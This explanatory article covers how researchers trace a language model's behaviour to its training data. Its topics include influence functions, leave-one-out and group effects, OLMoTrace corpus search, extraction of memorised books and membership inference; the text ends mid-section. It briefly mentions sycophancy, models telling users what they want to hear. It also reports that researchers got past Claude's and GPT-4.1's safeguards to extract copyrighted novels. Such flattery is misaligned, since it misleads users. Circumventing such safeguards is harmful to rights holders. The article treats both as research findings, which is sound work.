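# What mechanistic interpretability can reveal about how training data shape a model's behaviour

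## What it means to say that training data caused a behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers write a training procedure and run it on a very large collection of text, the training corpus. This process produces the rules the model uses to predict, so the developers don't write those rules themselves. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can train models without understanding the mechanisms the models learn, and almost always do. So when a model states a falsehood or recites somebody's telephone number, its developers often cannot say where the behaviour came from.

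Two fields can help answer that question. Training data attribution covers any method that attributes part of a model's behaviour to particular training examples, whether by searching the corpus, by calculation, or by retraining the model on altered data. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that turn a model's input into its output.

### From text to parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does with an input. Training starts from random values. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, lets the model predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually followed. The program then computes the gradient, which gives for every parameter the rate at which the loss would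 rise if that parameter went up slightly, and moves each parameter a small distance the other way. In its simplest form one step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(z, θ(t))

where θ(t) is the full set of parameters at step t, z the training example, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A real run averages the gradient over a batch of passages and repeats the step a great many times.

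Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses general text. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of training step to a much smaller set of prompts paired with the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. Because the model writes part of this data, removing one example also changes what it writes next, which changes the later training data. *RL-IF* (2026) tested how much this matters on FrozenLake, a small grid game. Over 256 retraining runs, scores that accounted for the changes in later data correlated at 0.69 with the measured effects of removing examples, compared with 0.54 for TracIn, an established method. The standard error on the lower figure is 0.17, so the advantage is suggestive at best.

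A model's final parameters don't show which documents shaped them, because a single training step can change every parameter and later steps change them again. Even a complete log of every step would not isolate one document's effect, because the gradient a document produces depends on the parameters at that moment, and these depend on everything the model trained on earlier. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) therefore notes that if an example first appears at step k, removing it and retraining changes every state of the model after step k. A document's contribution thus includes its effect on how the model learned from all the documents that followed.

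### What a trained model contains

As a model processes an input, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. These change from one prompt to the next, while the model's parameters stay the same. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total for each token position, so researchers can split the total into contributions from separate parts of the network.

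A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name, such as the colour blue or a refusal to answer. Early researchers looked for features in single neurons and found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that this hypothesis remains unproven for large language models.

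Researchers separate overlapping features by training a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One half of the network turns the activations into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and the other half rebuilds the activations from that list. A researcher then names an entry based on the texts that activate it. The name is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model does.

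A circuit is a set of connected components in a model that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied example contains an induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed its earlier occurrence. Given "A B C A B", it raises the probability of C. It relies on an attention head earlier in the network that passes along information about which token preceded each token.

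Researchers test whether an output depends on a feature or circuit by intervening on that component while the model runs. They can delete its contribution, replace it with the value it took on a different input, or strengthen it. If the output changes, it depended on the component, at least for the inputs tested.

### How a model computes an answer, and why it came to

All of these tools explain how a finished model computes an output. Data attribution instead addresses why training produced a model that computes the output in that way. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) distinguishes finding that a circuit exists from explaining which data caused it to form.

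Suppose a researcher deletes an induction head from a finished model and the model stops continuing repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues point out that this shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters from some point in training), not that the ability arose because the head formed. To test the stronger claim, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in 2022 so that an induction head could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier context in this way, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner.

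The survey by Barez and colleagues requires mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims through intervention. Training data attribution does not qualify, because it links a behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between. The survey includes it because researchers increasingly combine the two approaches, studying the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then checking it with a corpus search or an attribution method. Whether a method counts as mechanistic has little bearing on the worth of its evidence. Retraining a model without a document, for example, is a true intervention, although it acts on the data and leaves the internals unexamined.

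### Five claims about one false answer

Suppose that somebody asks a model when the bridge at Marlow Ferry, an invented town, opened. The model answers 1931. The true year is 1913, and a local history page on the web gives the wrong date. There are at least five things one might claim about the page, each stronger than the one before:

1. **Presence.** The page was in the training corpus.
2. **Match.** The model's answer repeats a statement on the page.
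3. **Removal effect.** Without the page, the trained model would have answered differently.
4. **Formation.** The page built the mechanism that produces the answer.
5. **Answerability.** Some person or organisation must answer for the error.

Training on the page does not guarantee that the model's answer will match it. The model may still answer 1913, or say that it does not know. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that some texts were so hard to predict, often because of bad formatting or foreign words, that even models trained on them did not learn them well.

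A match also does not show that removing the text would change the output. The model might have taken 1931 from another page, confused the bridge with its neighbour, or guessed. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of individual texts. For each of three corpora, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. They then compared how accurately models trained with and without a document predicted its tokens. The difference was 65 percentage points for an old news item in capital letters. It was only 3.61 and 3.56 points for two near-identical notices about stock options, which differed mainly in the company and the figures. A search would easily match a model's output to either notice, but removing that notice would barely change the model's predictions of its text.

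Even if retraining shows that removing the page changes the answer, it does not follow that the page built the mechanism behind the answer. A model needs machinery to read the question, retrieve a fact about a named object and put a year in the reply, and that machinery could have come from texts that never mention Marlow Ferry. The page may have supplied only the date. Chen and colleagues studied a related case in Pythia, a family of small open models. They identified the training samples with the most influence on induction heads, at most a tenth of the data in the period when the heads emerge, and blocked the models from learning from them. The heads appeared later or more weakly, but the models eventually reached comparable scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads' eventual formation is a "collective property" of the training data. Removing a document can therefore change when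 a mechanism appears without determining whether it appears.

Experiments on a model cannot by themselves establish who is accountable for its errors. The page's author may have made an honest mistake without knowing that anyone would train on the page. The developer chose the corpus, and another company may have offered the model to the public without checking its answers. Accountability depends on what duties each of them had, to whom, and what they could have foreseen, and courts apply their own tests of causation. A company could also be accountable for a false answer even if nobody ever finds its source.

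The claims are listed in order of strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating a short passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The influential training text was a set of paired English and Chinese sentences about a singer's career, which may have shaped the translation even though none of it matches the output.

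### Removing one document and removing both

The removal effect is the one claim of the five with an exact experimental definition. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour when one removes that example and retrains the model. If the behaviour of interest is the loss on some test text,

leave-one-out effect of z = L(test; θ without z) − L(test; θ)

and a positive value means that the model predicts the test text worse without z. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces the idea to statisticians' case-deletion diagnostics of 1982. Measuring it for each of n examples takes n + 1 training runs, which is out of the question for a large model. An influence function therefore estimates, from gradients and curvature, how the model would change if one example counted slightly more or less.

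Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the same quantity for a group S of examples. With f for any measure of behaviour,

group effect of S = f(θ without S) − f(θ)

and the leave-one-out effect is the case in which S has one member. It would be convenient if a group's effect were the sum of its members' effects. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for attribution, lists this as a working assumption of its methods. Two duplicate documents are enough to break it.

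Suppose pages A and B both say the bridge opened in 1931, and let f be the probability that the model gives that year. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Pages in the corpus | Probability of the answer 1931 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A only | 90% |
| B only | 90% |
| A and B | 90% |

The model trained on both pages. Removing only A leaves the probability at 90%, because B teaches the same thing, and removing only B leaves it there because A does. Both leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, but removing the two together lowers the probability by 88 points. This is called overdetermination, where several training examples would each have been enough to produce the behaviour, so removing any one changes nothing. Someone who tested the pages one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the behaviour.

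Measuring the effect of adding pages instead of removing them gives the opposite error. If the corpus starts with neither page, adding A alone gains 88 points, and so does adding B alone. Those effects sum to 176, but adding both pages gains only 88. Heo and colleagues describe both errors, noting that sums of single effects double-count near-duplicates when they are added and understate the effect of similar examples when they are removed. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. Here it gives each page 44 points. Computing it exactly requires a training run for every possible subset of the corpus, which means 2^n runs for n documents.

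Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove that the leave-one-out effect is exactly zero for every example with a duplicate, as in the example above, in an idealised model where training on one of a group of interchangeable examples has the same effect as training on the whole group. Real copies are seldom fully redundant, since a second copy may well strengthen what was learned from the first. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in real text, where the more duplicates a document had, the less its own presence mattered. Their stock-option notices look like a case of this. The experiment does not give the effect of removing all the notices, though, because random quarters of a corpus will seldom leave out every one.

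Statisticians encountered this problem long before language models. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) describes "masking", in which the presence of several influential observations prevents tests that delete one at a time from detecting them. It tests random groups instead. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) describes the same problem for clusters of training points. For Marlow Ferry, the practical difficulty is finding the group. An investigator can easily remove exact copies, but a paraphrase, a translation or a table with the same wrong date might also keep the model giving the same answer.

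### Causes other than the data

A leave-one-out experiment varies the training data and either holds everything else fixed or averages over it. Many of the factors it holds fixed also cause the behaviour. Architecture is one of them, since the altered one-layer models gained an ability that ordinary one-layer models never acquire.

Chance also affects a model's behaviour. The random seed sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the training data, so two models trained on identical data can give different answers to the same question. Barez and colleagues cite work in which capabilities mostly emerged at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially. This variation can hide the effect of a single document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment with a small network in which the outputs after removing different single examples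 were so noisy, and so alike, that predicted and measured effects hardly correlated. Averaging over many runs revealed small, predictable shifts, but it requires a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences, using 50 seeds and the smallest version of GPT-2. If the model at Marlow Ferry gives 1931 under some seeds and 1913 under others, the sensible claim is that the page made the wrong year more likely.

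Developers sometimes choose the order of the training data, so order can matter apart from the seed. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing a model one task before another led it to learn the two in separable circuits, which made it easier to train the model later to refuse one of them. Reward signals also shape behaviour. The survey attributes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, mainly to the training that follows pretraining. A reward for confident answers could lead a model to name a year for the bridge when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, even if no document about Marlow Ferry changed.

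The prompt also causes a model's behaviour, and is the easiest cause to check. If a user asks why the bridge opened as late as 1931, the model may repeat the date from the question regardless of what its training data contained.

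## Matching a model's outputs to text in its training data

Of the five claims about the Marlow Ferry page, presence and match are the easiest to check. An investigator with the training corpus can search it for the words of the model's answer. Without the corpus, the investigator can test whether the model recites the page or gives the page's wording an unusually high probability. Neither approach requires retraining the model or studying its internals.

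### Searching trillions of tokens

In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear in its training data. It works on OLMo, a family of models whose training data Ai2 publishes in full. The data for the 32-billion-parameter version contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through fine-tuning (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Because no program could scan all of that for every answer, OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array, which Ai2 builds once.

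A suffix of a text is everything from some starting point to the end. The word "banana" has six, one for each letter. A suffix array lists their starting points in the alphabetical order of the suffixes:

| Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of at least one suffix, and suffixes that begin alike are next to each other in the list. To find "an", a program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether "an" belongs above or below that point, and repeats this on the remaining half until it reaches "ana" and "anana". These suffixes start at letters 4 and 2, which are the two places where "an" occurs. Doubling the length of the text adds only one step to the search, so about 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace uses the same method with tokens instead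 of letters.

The list is also useful when the search term does not occur in the corpus. Suppose the whole corpus is the word "banana" and a model outputs "bandana". In the list, "bandana" would fall between "banana" and "na". One of these two neighbours always shares the longest beginning with the search term, and here it is "banana", with "ban" in common. A single lookup therefore finds the longest matching prefix, which is the longest string that starts at a given point in the output and occurs in the corpus.

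The program repeats the lookup from every position in the output. For "bandana" the results are "ban", "an", "n", nothing, "ana", "na" and "a". It then drops each match that lies inside a longer one, which leaves the maximal matching spans, "ban" and "ana".

A real answer contains many such spans, most of them ordinary phrases. OLMoTrace excludes any that cross a sentence or line break or cut a word in half. It then scores each remaining span by multiplying the corpus frequencies of its tokens, so long spans with rare words score lowest. It keeps the lowest-scoring spans, at most five for every 100 tokens in the answer. For each span it retrieves up to ten documents, and it ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring shared keywords that is also used as a baseline for influence methods. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and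 retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

### What the matches have explained

Ai2's *Going beyond open data* describes the most persuasive published example. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model wrongly gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the wording in fine-tuning examples, and Ai2 then removed content with cutoff dates from the fine-tuning data of the 32-billion-parameter model. Text collected before 2023 is unlikely to contain a chatbot giving that date, so the fine-tuning examples are a very plausible source, but Ai2 writes only that the model "may have learned" the date from them. Ai2 does not report retraining the smaller model without those examples, which would have tested this.

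Its other examples are weaker evidence of where an output came from. OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool returned ten documents with the same words. With that many copies, removing any one of them would probably not change the model's output. OLMo also solved a competition problem that required counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10. Its line of working, ending in 210, appears verbatim in the fine-tuning data, and Ai2 suggests that the model could have memorised it. But anyone who does the calculation correctly in standard notation will write the same line, so the match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out.

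Many matches are irrelevant. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a later OLMo model for his conference biography. The draft falsely described him as a co-founder of one AI company and an employee of another. OLMoTrace matched stock phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a document about somebody else, and none of the documents he saw explained the errors. Liu and colleagues used a language model to grade the relevance of the retrieved documents, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked ones relevant. They warn against treating any retrieved document as a cause of the output. In an interview for *Meet OLMoTrace*, Liu described the results as "some associations" that may deserve a closer look.

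### Memorisation and extraction

A long passage is better evidence than a stock phrase. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training data verbatim or nearly so, and researchers usually measure it by extraction, which means prompting the model to produce the passage. In the standard test they take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50. Because models normally choose each token partly at random, a more informative measure is the probability of the exact continuation:

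p = Pr(x51 | x1…x50) × Pr(x52 | x1…x51) × … × Pr(x100 | x1…x99)

A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 50 is about 0.005. Few passages are predictable enough for a model to average 90% per token unless it has memorised them.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models whose parameters are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. Half of the 200 were chosen at random, and the rest included popular titles and works by authors suing Meta. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated p at each position. They measured coverage,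 the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability reaches a chosen threshold.

The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs. All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | Harry Potter, p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 50% |
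|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

A book's presence in the corpus is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has memorised it. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage in the two Llama models above, even at a threshold of 0.1%. But although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, it generated a nearly exact copy of the entire 304-page Harry Potter novel from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D". The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

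A low figure may also reflect how the test was run. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in the same model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Failing to extract a text therefore does not show that the model has not memorised it, let alone that it was absent from training.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this kind of recitation. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening passage, asked for the continuation, and kept asking until the model refused, the book ended or their budget ran out. They then measured the share of the book that appeared in the output in long, near-verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, this was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3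 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers used different settings for different models and had to get past safeguards only for Claude and GPT-4.1, so the scores do not rank the models by how much they memorised. Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven in-copyright books, and most of the experiments recovered 10% or less.

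### When a match is evidence of memorisation

Extracting a passage is convincing evidence that a model trained on it only if a model that had never seen the passage would be very unlikely to produce it. To check this, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every continuation in the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* had a probability under 10⁻¹³%, far below their 0.1% threshold for counting an extraction.

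They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced text in only four small areas of the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had almost certainly learned these from other sources that quote them. A genuine extraction therefore shows that a passage was in the training data, but not which document the model learned it from. The passage may appear in many documents, so an investigator who wants to know what removing one copy would do still faces the problem of duplicates.

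Researchers commonly require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used a much lower threshold for its headline results. It fine-tuned commercial models on an author's books, prompted them with detailed plot summaries of excerpts from other books, and generated 100 texts per excerpt. It counted every run of five or more words that also occurred anywhere in the book, and reported coverage as high as 85–90%.

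Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this procedure is invalid. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could occur in any novel, and the method generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so many phrases could match by chance. The summaries may also leak the book's wording, and the paper he criticises includes no test on books the models had not seen. Cooper has a stake in how researchers measure memorisation because he led the 2025 book study, but anyone can check his objections against the published method. He accepts that the paper's longest matches, which are hundreds of words long, are real extraction.

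Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be. They gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for 1.84% of comparable passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore text the model could predict without having memorised it.

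Their remedy is to set the threshold using text that the model cannot have seen. An investigator collects N control passages that resemble the suspect passage in source, format and length, scores them all by the same procedure, and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect passage) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 controls scores as high as the passage, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The comparison also identifies bad prompts, such as one that contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. The controls then score just as high, so the test does not indicate memorisation.

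### Testing whether a text was in the training set

The owner of the Marlow Ferry page might suspect that a company trained a model on the page even though the model never recites it. Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training set. Most methods use the model's loss on the text, because a model should predict text better after training on it. A method can be right fairly often on average and still never identify a single text with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposed judging methods by how many members of the training set they find while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier methods did badly on this measure.

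Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference methods often produce false positives on text that closely resembles a training example. They imagine an auditor presenting a result in court, and the accused company discrediting it by showing that the method also flags similar texts that were never in the training set. For Marlow Ferry, a copy of the page on another site could also cause a false positive.

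Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a more general objection. The false-positive rate for a text x is

Pr(the test flags x | the model trained without x)

and measuring it requires models that trained on the same data apart from x. Outsiders don't know what the data were, and training another large model would cost too much in any case. Researchers have looked for substitutes, and Zhang, Das and colleagues reject the main ones. Articles published after the model's training can serve as known non-members, but they discuss newer events in a somewhat different style, so the model might find the older article easier to predict without ever having trained on it.

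Unpublished drafts of the same work are another substitute, but a finished text usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, so the model might predict it more easily for that reason alone. Even perfectly matched alternatives would leave a further problem, because publishing a text changes what other people write, and so changes the rest of the training data. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the version about Leo, because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry.

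A valid test is possible for owners who prepare before they publish. The owner draws a marker text at random from a set of equally likely candidates, such as nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the page's code where only an automated crawler is likely to read it. Later the owner ranks all the candidates by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the marker, nothing in the model depends on which candidate the owner drew, so the marker is as likely to land at one rank as at another. The chance of a false positive is then bounded:

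false-positive rate ≤ k / number of candidates

where k is the lowest rank the owner will accept as proof. With 1,000 candidates, a marker among the ten with the lowest loss gives a rate of at most 1%. The owner needs no second model, because the randomness comes from the draw. The method does nothing for pages that companies have already collected, though, and a developer who strips hidden text from web pages would defeat it. A poor rank proves nothing either, since models fail to memorise most of what they train on.

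Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarks, which a publisher creates by favouring certain words according to a secret random key. They cite detection with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked, but few publishers could supply that much of a pretraining corpus. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a wrapper for existing methods that limits the expected share of false positives among the texts flagged. This guarantee holds on average over many texts, so it does not answer an objection about one text and one model.

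The control passages that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues recommend are open to the same objection, since they too use later text as a stand-in for a model trained without the suspect passage. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the match between the controls and the suspect passage. How much this matters depends on the passage. Zhang, Das and colleagues themselves accept the extraction of long passages as sound evidence, and a slight difference in style could hardly explain a gap of a dozen orders of magnitude. But Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also treat some continuations with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ as evidence that Llama 3.1 70B memorised them, and that inference depends entirely on how well the controls match. Extraction tests can't help with an answer as short as "1931", because a model could easily produce the year by chance.

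### What a search for matching words misses

Suppose the model answers, "The bridge at Marlow Ferry opened in 1931." If the local history page reads "the first carts crossed in the spring of 1931", a search for verbatim spans will miss it and return pages about other bridges that "opened in 1931". A keyword search for the town's name would probably find the page, but would fail if the source were in a language that spells the name differently. The model might also have combined two pages that don't contain the answer individually, one stating that the bridge opened in the same year as the town hall and another dating the town hall to 1931.

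Verbatim matching is fragile, as tests on computer code show. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. Longer passages are the best evidence when the wording is intact, but here they were harder to trace. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many other files also contained, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranks.

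Some behaviours have no characteristic wording, so there is no single string to search for. A model can flatter users, refuse certain requests or apply a method of reasoning to new problems in thousands of differently worded answers.

Corpus search also requires access to the training data, which few developers release. Willison notes that when Ai2 compared Olmo 3 with other models whose training data are open, it named only Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. For the commercial models in the book study, outsiders have to rely on extraction and membership inference, which can provide evidence that a text was in the training data but cannot show that it was absent. With an open corpus, researchers can also check for absence. Ai2 quotes a researcher, Marone, who credits open models with giving his team confidence to state what was or was not in the training data. However, a search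 can establish absence only for the exact wording searched. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) cautions that it is often hard to be certain that a given sequence was not in the training data, and a reworded copy of the Marlow Ferry page could remain in the corpus after a search for the original finds nothing.

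## Estimating how much each training example influenced an output

Finding the Marlow Ferry page in a corpus search doesn't show how the model would have answered without it. Retraining the model without the page would show that, but would require a full training run for each suspect document. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example. They calculate how a very small change in the example's weight would affect the model, then extrapolate to removing the example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the technique from statistics to deep learning.

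### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples, and suppose that training has found the parameters θ at which J is lowest. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training would then minimise

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

and the lowest point would move as ε grows. The gradient at the new lowest point, θ(ε), is zero, because at a minimum no small step lowers the loss:

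∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Since the left side is zero for every small ε, its rate of change is zero as well. At ε = 0 this gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here dθ/dε is the rate at which the best parameters change as the weight grows. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in every direction. Rearranging gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

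An investigator usually cares less about the parameters than about some behaviour f, such as the log-probability of the answer "1931". The chain rule gets from one to the other by multiplying by the gradient of f:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The first factor, ∇f(θ), measures how sensitive the behaviour is to each parameter. The last, ∇L(z, θ), is the gradient of the loss on the example, which determines how training on that example changes the parameters. This gradient tends to be large when the model predicts the example badly, so unusual examples can have a lot of influence. The minus sign reflects that training moves the parameters against the gradient.

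H⁻¹ converts the pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training examples, because the parameters move little in directions that would sharply increase the loss on those examples and much further in directions that would barely affect it. In their example, a simple model distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. If H⁻¹ is left out, every training image of a 7 appears to help the model classify a test image of a 7. Many of them actually made the model less likely to recognise the test image as a 7, because the model represented them as very different from it.

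In the average loss each example has a weight of 1/n, so removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n:

f(θ without z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, and it requires no retraining.

### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose that the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model has a single parameter θ, its guess at a typical value. With half the squared error as the loss,

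L(z, θ) = ½ (z − θ)²

the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 3. The gradient for an example is θ − z, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so dθ/dε = 3, and giving the 6 more weight raises the mean. Removing the 6 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that the mean will fall from 3 to 2. Retraining on the remaining numbers, 1 and 2, gives 1.5.

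| Numbers removed | Mean predicted by the formula | Mean after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

The last row adds up the predicted shifts for 1 and 2, which are 2/3 and 1/3. The formula is wrong in every row because it follows a straight line where the true response is a curve. In this model one can write the curve down exactly. With extra weight ε on the number 6, the best θ is

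θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε) / (1 + ε)

This curve has a slope of 3 at ε = 0, which matches the formula, but by ε = −1/3 it has bent away from the line and reached 1.5.

The bend arises because the formula keeps the Hessian, H, at 1, although each example supplies a third of the curvature and removing it removes that third. Without the 6, the curvature is 2/3, and dividing the predicted shift of −1 by 2/3 gives the true shift of −1.5. The same correction works for every row. Removing 1 and 2 leaves a third of the curvature, so the predicted shift of +1 becomes +3, and the mean moves to 6.

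In this model, the error depends on how much of the data remains. Removing one document from a corpus of billions would leave almost all of it, so this particular error would be negligible. It matters when an investigator wants to remove a large group. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can move the parameters too far for a straight-line estimate. It adds a second-order term, which brought the predictions for linear models closer to the truth. Adding up the exact effects of single removals would also give the wrong answer, as with the two Marlow Ferry pages. Removing 1 raises the mean by 1 and removing 2 raises it by 0.5, so the sum predicts a mean of only 4.5 when both are removed.

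Applying the chain rule can add to the error. Suppose the behaviour is the model's loss on a new number, 4. At the mean of 3, this loss is 0.5 and its gradient is −1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 raises the loss by 1, to 1.5. The true loss after retraining is 3.125, because the mean moves further than predicted and the squared error grows faster than linearly.

### When the model has not reached a minimum

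The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Large networks meet neither condition, because many parameter settings fit the data equally well and developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer describes how a minimum moves.

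A common remedy is to change the question. In 2022 Bae and colleagues proposed the proximal Bregman response function, which starts from the parameters the model actually has. It gives one example extra weight and adds two penalties, one for changing the model's predictions on the training data and one for moving the parameters. The resulting formula is almost the same:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

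G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that has no negative curvature. The term λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, adds a little curvature in every direction, so the inverse always exists.

The new score measures how the finished model would shift if it learned slightly more from an example while otherwise staying as it is. This tells us less than knowing what a model trained without the example would have done. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) use this version in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, but expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. For Marlow Ferry, it might detect that the page supplied the date, but it is poorly suited to finding the texts that taught the model to look up dates.

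### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10²⁷ operations.

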